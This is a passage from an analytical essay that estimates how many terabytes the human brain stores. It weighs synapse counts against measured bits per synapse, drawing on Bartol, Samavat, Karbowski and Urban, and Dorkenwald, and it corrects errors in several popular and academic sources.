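This is 5 to 19% of Tang and colleagues' total for the neocortex. It leaves out the cerebellum's smaller interneurons, but those interneurons would have to receive several times as many synapses as the Purkinje cells to justify a factor of 2.3. A factor of 1.1 to 1.5 for the whole brain fits the evidence better. Multiplying 164 trillion by that factor gives 1.8 to 2.5 × 10^14 synapses, which is the lower half of AI Impacts' range.

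### Applying 7,000 synapses to every neuron

AI Impacts caught an error that would have made its count much larger. In April 2015, Wikipedia said that each of the brain's 100 billion neurons had 7,000 synapses on average, or 7 × 10^14 in total. Wikipedia cited Drachman, but AI Impacts noticed that Drachman's sentence is only about neocortical neurons. With the more precise count of 86 billion neurons in the whole brain, the same mistake gives 6 × 10^14, mostly by assigning granule cells thousands of synapses each that they don't have.

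Knight (2025), in *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer*, makes this multiplication:

86 billion neurons × 7,000 synapses × 4.7 bits = 2.8 × 10^15 bits, or about 350 terabytes

Knight notes that 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum and that the figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron describes cortical pyramidal cells, but still treats it as a plausible average for all neurons. AI Impacts' synapse count, with the same 4.7 bits per synapse, gives 106 to 188 terabytes. This would strengthen Knight's argument that a lifetime of conscious experience needs 3.4 times more information than the brain can hold, raising that figure to between 6 and 11 times. Knight also claims support from Landauer, but gives Landauer's estimate as 10^13 to 10^14 bits, when it was about 10^9.

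Many sources do this calculation with rounder numbers. Carlsmith found that most estimates lie between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and quoted a textbook that gets this range from an average of 1,000 to 10,000 connections per neuron. The upper end requires every neuron in the brain to have as many synapses as a well-connected cortical neuron.

### What the count means for storage

The table shows how much the brain would store under the one-byte rule. It uses AI Impacts' scaling factors for AI Impacts' synapse count and factors of 1.1 to 1.5 for the other counts.

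| Source of the count | Neocortex | Whole brain | At one byte per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 1.4 × 10^14 | 1.8–3.2 × 10^14 | 180–320 TB |
| Tang and colleagues | 1.64 × 10^14 | 1.8–2.5 × 10^14 | 180–250 TB |
| Shapson-Coe and colleagues, by volume | 0.7–1.0 × 10^14 | 0.8–1.5 × 10^14 | 80–150 TB |
| Shapson-Coe and colleagues, by neuron | 1.1–1.5 × 10^14 | 1.3–2.3 × 10^14 | 130–230 TB |

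Tang and colleagues' count deserves the most weight because they sampled all four regions of the neocortex in five people. Even if the lowest result in the table is right, the number of synapses changes the storage estimate by only about a factor of three, from 80 to 250 terabytes. Assuming one byte per synapse instead of one bit changes it by a factor of eight.

The top of the headline range, 100 terabytes, is therefore just about compatible with one byte per synapse if the true synapse count is near the bottom of the table. The lower end is too small, because it allows for only 10^13 synapses at that rate, and the Purkinje cells alone may receive that many.

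## How much one synapse can store

The one-byte rule requires a synapse to have 256 distinguishable strengths. Four months after AI Impacts published the storage page, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) estimated in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* that synapses in one part of the rat brain have 26.

### Two synapses with the same history

A neuron sends signals along a fibre called an axon and receives them on branches called dendrites. Most excitatory synapses sit on dendritic spines, small bulges on a dendrite, and a spine with a larger head generally has a stronger synapse. Occasionally one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both then receive the same incoming signals and are exposed to much the same activity in the receiving cell. If this shared history sets their strength precisely, the two spines should end up the same size, so any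 difference between them shows how imprecise the process is.

Bartol and colleagues looked for such pairs in electron microscope images of the hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories of facts. They reconstructed a 6 × 6 × 5 micrometre block of rat tissue, which contained 449 synapses and 287 complete spines. They found 20 pairs in that block and in tissue from two other rats. They excluded three that came from an unusual cluster in which one swelling of an axon served three spines.

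In the other 17 pairs, the two spine heads had nearly the same volume. The median coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 8.3%. Seventeen pairs of spines chosen at random would match this closely only about once in 5,000 draws. When one axon contacted two different dendrites, the coefficient was 39%, and those spines matched no better than spines paired at random.

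The paired spines covered a 60-fold range of volumes. To count the distinguishable strengths, Bartol and colleagues filled this range with overlapping bell curves, spaced so that an ideal observer could tell neighbouring strengths apart 69% of the time. Each strength then has to be about 17% larger than the one below it:

ln 60 ÷ ln(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26 strengths

log2 26 ≈ 4.7 bits

The factor 1.015 is the number of standard deviations on either side of the mean that covers 69% of a bell curve. For 256 strengths to fit into the same range, as the one-byte rule requires, the variation would have to be about 0.8%, a tenth of the variation measured in the pairs.

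Bartol and colleagues call 26 a minimum, because errors in measuring the spines may have made the pairs look less alike than they are. But 69% is a lenient standard for telling two strengths apart. A 76% standard lowers the count to 23 strengths, or 4.5 bits. The choice of standard has little effect on the number of bits, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of strengths.

A cell also can't read 4.7 bits from a synapse immediately, because synapses often fail to transmit a spike. If a synapse responds to one spike in ten, it takes about 1,300 spikes to average the randomness down to 8.3%, or about 22 minutes at one spike per second. A synapse that responds half the time needs 145 spikes, or about two and a half minutes. The paper uses these times to argue that spines must average their history over minutes when they adjust their size, but a cell would need just as long to read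 the stored value that precisely. Someone who recalls a name within a second must therefore be relying on many synapses, each read imprecisely.

### A second analysis of the same tissue

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the ten pairs in the main block and got a median variation of 12%. The increase from 8.3% probably comes mostly from the formula. For a pair of values, their version of the standard deviation is 1.41 times the simpler version, and 8.3% × 1.41 is 11.7%. With 12%, the 2015 calculation would give 19 strengths, or 4.2 bits.

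The new method sorts all 288 spine heads by volume into bins, each as wide as the median difference within a pair. Every bin starts at the smallest spine not yet in one, so stretches of the range without any spines don't count. The result was 24 occupied bins. If spines used all 24 equally, a spine's size would carry log2 24 = 4.59 bits. In fact the fullest bin held 36 spines, three times its equal share. Weighting each bin by the fraction p of spines in it gives the entropy:

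sum of p × log2(1/p) over the 24 bins = 4.1 bits

This is as much information as 17 equally common sizes would carry. The method is also less sensitive to outliers. Adding one very large spine from an older dataset raises the count from 24 to 25, while the 2015 method gives 39 strengths when applied to the whole range, including that spine.

However, some of the 4.1 bits must be noise. A bin is only as wide as the median difference within a pair, so half of the pairs differ by more than that, and their two synapses necessarily fall into different bins despite having the same history. If the random variation follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a median of 12% within pairs implies a standard deviation of about 18% for a single synapse. Noise of that size, sorted into the same bins, would have an entropy of about 2.1 bits. That leaves roughly 2 bits that reflect a synapse's history.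 This is a rough estimate because it is based on only ten pairs.

The Salk Institute's press release, *Upgrading brain storage* (2024), mistakenly states that each of the 24 strength categories held between 4.1 and 4.6 bits. The 4.1 bits are an average over the whole distribution, and 4.59 bits is the most that 24 categories could carry. Finding a spine in the fullest category, which holds one spine in eight, conveys 3 bits, while finding one in a category with a single spine out of 288 would convey 8.2. A reader who took the release literally could multiply by 24 and conclude that a synapse stores about 100 bits.

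The release also quotes Terrence Sejnowski, the senior author, as saying that the brain can store 10 times more information than previously thought. The paper compares its result with the assumption that synapses are on-off switches, which hold one bit, so the increase is a factor of four to five. The paper's result is slightly below the 2015 figure and about half the one-byte rule's figure.

### Spine sizes in other brains

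Both estimates come from one region of the rat brain. Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, collected published spine measurements from eight kinds of mammal, including humans. They had no pairs to show how precisely a brain sets a spine's size, so they calculated the precision from the spine's internal skeleton. Filaments of the protein actin hold a spine in shape, and they grow and shrink in units of 7 nanometres. If these units are added and removed at random, the size of a typical spine fluctuates by a predictable amount, which Karbowski and Urban treat as the smallest meaningful difference in size. For the average spine in one set of rat hippocampus data, this is about 36% of its volume.

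With steps this coarse, spine volumes and areas hold between 1.9 and 3.4 bits, or 4 to 10 sizes. The volumes hold 2.7 to 2.8 bits in the rat hippocampus and about 3.2 bits in the cingulate cortex of two people, aged 40 and 85. These values depend heavily on the model of actin, since halving the step would add exactly one bit to each. In the rat cerebellum, where spines are nearly uniform, the volumes hold only about 1.1 bits, so using a single value for every synapse in the brain is a crude simplification.

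Entropy counts all variation larger than the step as information, whatever caused it. Karbowski and Urban's highest values, four to five bits, are for spine length. But Bartol and colleagues had found that synapses with the same history matched well in the volume of the spine's head but not in the length of its neck. Spine length can evidently vary a lot without reflecting much of the spine's past, and some of the variation in volume may be equally uninformative.

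### What paired synapses share in the cortex

Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, tested this more directly in the visual cortex of a mouse. They mapped the connections between 334 pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, and found 160 cases of one cell making two synapses on another. The two synapses were typically 46.5 micrometres apart, and many were on different branches, whereas the rat pairs had been within a few micrometres of each other on one dendrite.

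The spine volumes fit a mixture of two overlapping groups, one centred on about 0.04 cubic micrometres and the other on about 0.17. Both spines belonged to the small group in 49% of the pairs and to the large group in 33%, and only 18% of pairs were mixed. When both spines were in the same group, the exact size of one did not predict the exact size of the other.

If a shared history affects only whether a synapse is small or large, the synapse stores at most one bit of learned information, however many sizes it can take. Even that bit is noisy, since with these percentages, knowing one spine's group provides only about 0.3 bits about the other's.

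The graded part of the size might still store some information. Dorkenwald and colleagues suspect that most of this variation comes from spontaneous fluctuations, which continue even when experimenters block neural activity with drugs. They also consider whether it reflects signals local to a small stretch of the cell. The synapses in each rat pair were close enough to share such signals, which might be why their sizes matched so precisely.

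Dorkenwald and colleagues prefer the reading in which synapses behave like switches with two states, but they call it tentative. The two groups disappear when the researchers include synapses from axons whose cells lie outside the reconstructed block, perhaps because those axons come from a mixture of cell types. They also point out that the sizes of paired synapses aren't correlated in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus. One bit is therefore a plausible limit for some connections in the cortex, but nobody has shown that it applies to the whole brain.

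### From bits to terabytes

The table multiplies these results by AI Impacts' count of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses.

| Bits per synapse | Basis | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On-off switch, the most that the two-state part of size in Dorkenwald and colleagues could hold | 23–40 TB |
| 2.7 | Karbowski and Urban, rat hippocampus | 61–108 TB |
| 3.2 | Karbowski and Urban, human cingulate cortex | 72–128 TB |
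| 4.1 | Samavat and colleagues, rat hippocampus | 92–164 TB |
| 4.7 | Bartol and colleagues, rat hippocampus | 106–188 TB |
| 8 | One-byte rule | 180–320 TB |

The one-byte rule overestimates storage per synapse by a factor of 1.7 to 8. AI Impacts' headline range, which requires 0.25 to 4.4 bits per synapse, fits better and includes every measured value in the table except 4.7. All of these studies measured excitatory synapses on spines, but about a third of the synapses in Shapson-Coe and colleagues' piece of human cortex were inhibitory. The table is based on the assumption that these store as much as excitatory ones.

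Popular accounts of the 2015 result often give the brain's capacity as a petabyte, a figure unrelated to Reber's older 2.5 petabytes. At 4.7 bits per synapse, a petabyte would take:

10^15 bytes × 8 ÷ 4.7 = 1.7 × 10^15 synapses

This is five to nine times AI Impacts' count, and more than even the highest of the usual estimates, 10^15.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, May 2026), a paper on how much machine thought a civilisation's energy supply could support, still puts the brain's storage at 10^15 bytes, or one petabyte. Sharma cites Bartol and colleagues for "roughly 4.7 distinguishable states per synapse", but they found 4.7 bits, which is 26 states. A synapse with 4.7 states would hold only 2.2 bits. Sharma assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, which would store 59 to 588 terabytes at 4.7 bits each. Only the top of that range is close to a petabyte. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's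 conclusions, because they concern processing speed.

### What a network can get back out

All the totals in the table are raw capacity. In mathematical models of memory, the information a network can retrieve is often much less.

Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, modelled a single neuron that receives a series of random on-off patterns and adjusts its synapses after each one. New patterns gradually overwrite old ones. The neuron must then distinguish patterns it has learned from ones it has never received, and each pattern it recognises perfectly counts as one bit. With two-state synapses, the neuron retrieves at most 0.115 bits per synapse, even under the best learning rule. Beyond a critical number of synapses, the total information stored grows only with the square root of their number. Giving each synapse more states helps at first, but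 the benefit levels off.

At 0.115 bits per synapse, AI Impacts' synapse count would give 2.6 to 4.6 terabytes, less than half the low end of the headline range. That is still about 20,000 times Landauer's estimate of what people remember, so losses of this kind can't explain most of the gap between AI Impacts' estimate and Landauer's. The 0.115-bit figure is specific to a task in which the neuron answers only yes or no. Barrett and van Rossum note that a classic model by Willshaw reaches 0.69 bits per two-state synapse when the task is to produce one pattern in response to another, although Willshaw measured information differently. At that rate the brain would store 16 to 28 terabytes.

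Theoretical limits like these often assume infinitely large networks. Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014), in *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*, compared such predictions with simulated networks of tens of thousands of neurons. Networks shown each pattern only once reached 20 to 40% of the predicted capacity. Allowing small errors in recall raised the amount stored by about 30%.

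AI Impacts lists dependence between synapses as a reason for a lower total, but it can also help a network store information. Fan and Mysore (2024), in *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities*, found that the synapses in a model network jointly hold more information about a stored pattern than the sum of what each holds alone. For example, suppose two on-off synapses record a yes by being in the same state and a no by being in different states. Reading the answer requires both synapses. Studying synapses one at a time can therefore miss stored information. As with the shared neurons in Reber's argument, though, this dependence can't raise the raw capacity.

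### Storage in the wiring and outside synapses

The table does leave out one potentially large store, the choice of which neurons connect. Suppose that synapses occupy one in ten of the places where they could form. Specifying which places takes:

[0.1 × log2(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log2(1/0.9)] ÷ 0.1 = 4.7 bits per synapse

By coincidence, this equals the 2015 estimate for strength, so in this example the wiring would double the raw capacity.

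Networks can use this kind of storage, at least in theory. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues, 2014) models a network that removes synapses not needed for its memories and grows new ones at random, keeping those that prove useful. In a small example, removing the silent synapses cut their number from 49 to 28 without changing what the network could recall, so the information stored per synapse rose by a factor of 1.75. The model stored far more per synapse than networks that can only adjust the strengths of fixed connections.

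Other models give similar results. *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* (2021) reports that a sparsely connected network of two-state synapses can store more information per synapse than a fully connected one. *Binary Willshaw learning yields high synaptic capacity for long-term familiarity memory* (2012) reports more than one bit per two-state synapse, which is possible because it divides the total information by the number of functional synapses only, although silent synapses also carry information. These models can't be used to determine how much of a human brain's wiring records experience and how much comes from development, so the 4.7 bits in the example are not a measurement that can be added to the table.

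The evidence for storage outside synapses is weaker. Bartol and colleagues compared spines surrounded or touched by glia with spines farther from glia and found the same distribution of sizes. Nearby glia therefore don't seem to affect spine size in this tissue, but the comparison can't show whether glia themselves store information.

Another candidate is CaMKII, an enzyme inside the spine that adds up calcium signals over minutes to hours. Bartol and colleagues propose that spines use it to average their history of signals. But this record helps set the spine's size, so counting it separately would count some information twice. Samavat and colleagues write that other biochemical and structural stores could add to their estimate, but they don't measure any. AI Impacts may be right that storage outside synapses would raise the total, but none of these studies gives a number of bytes to add.
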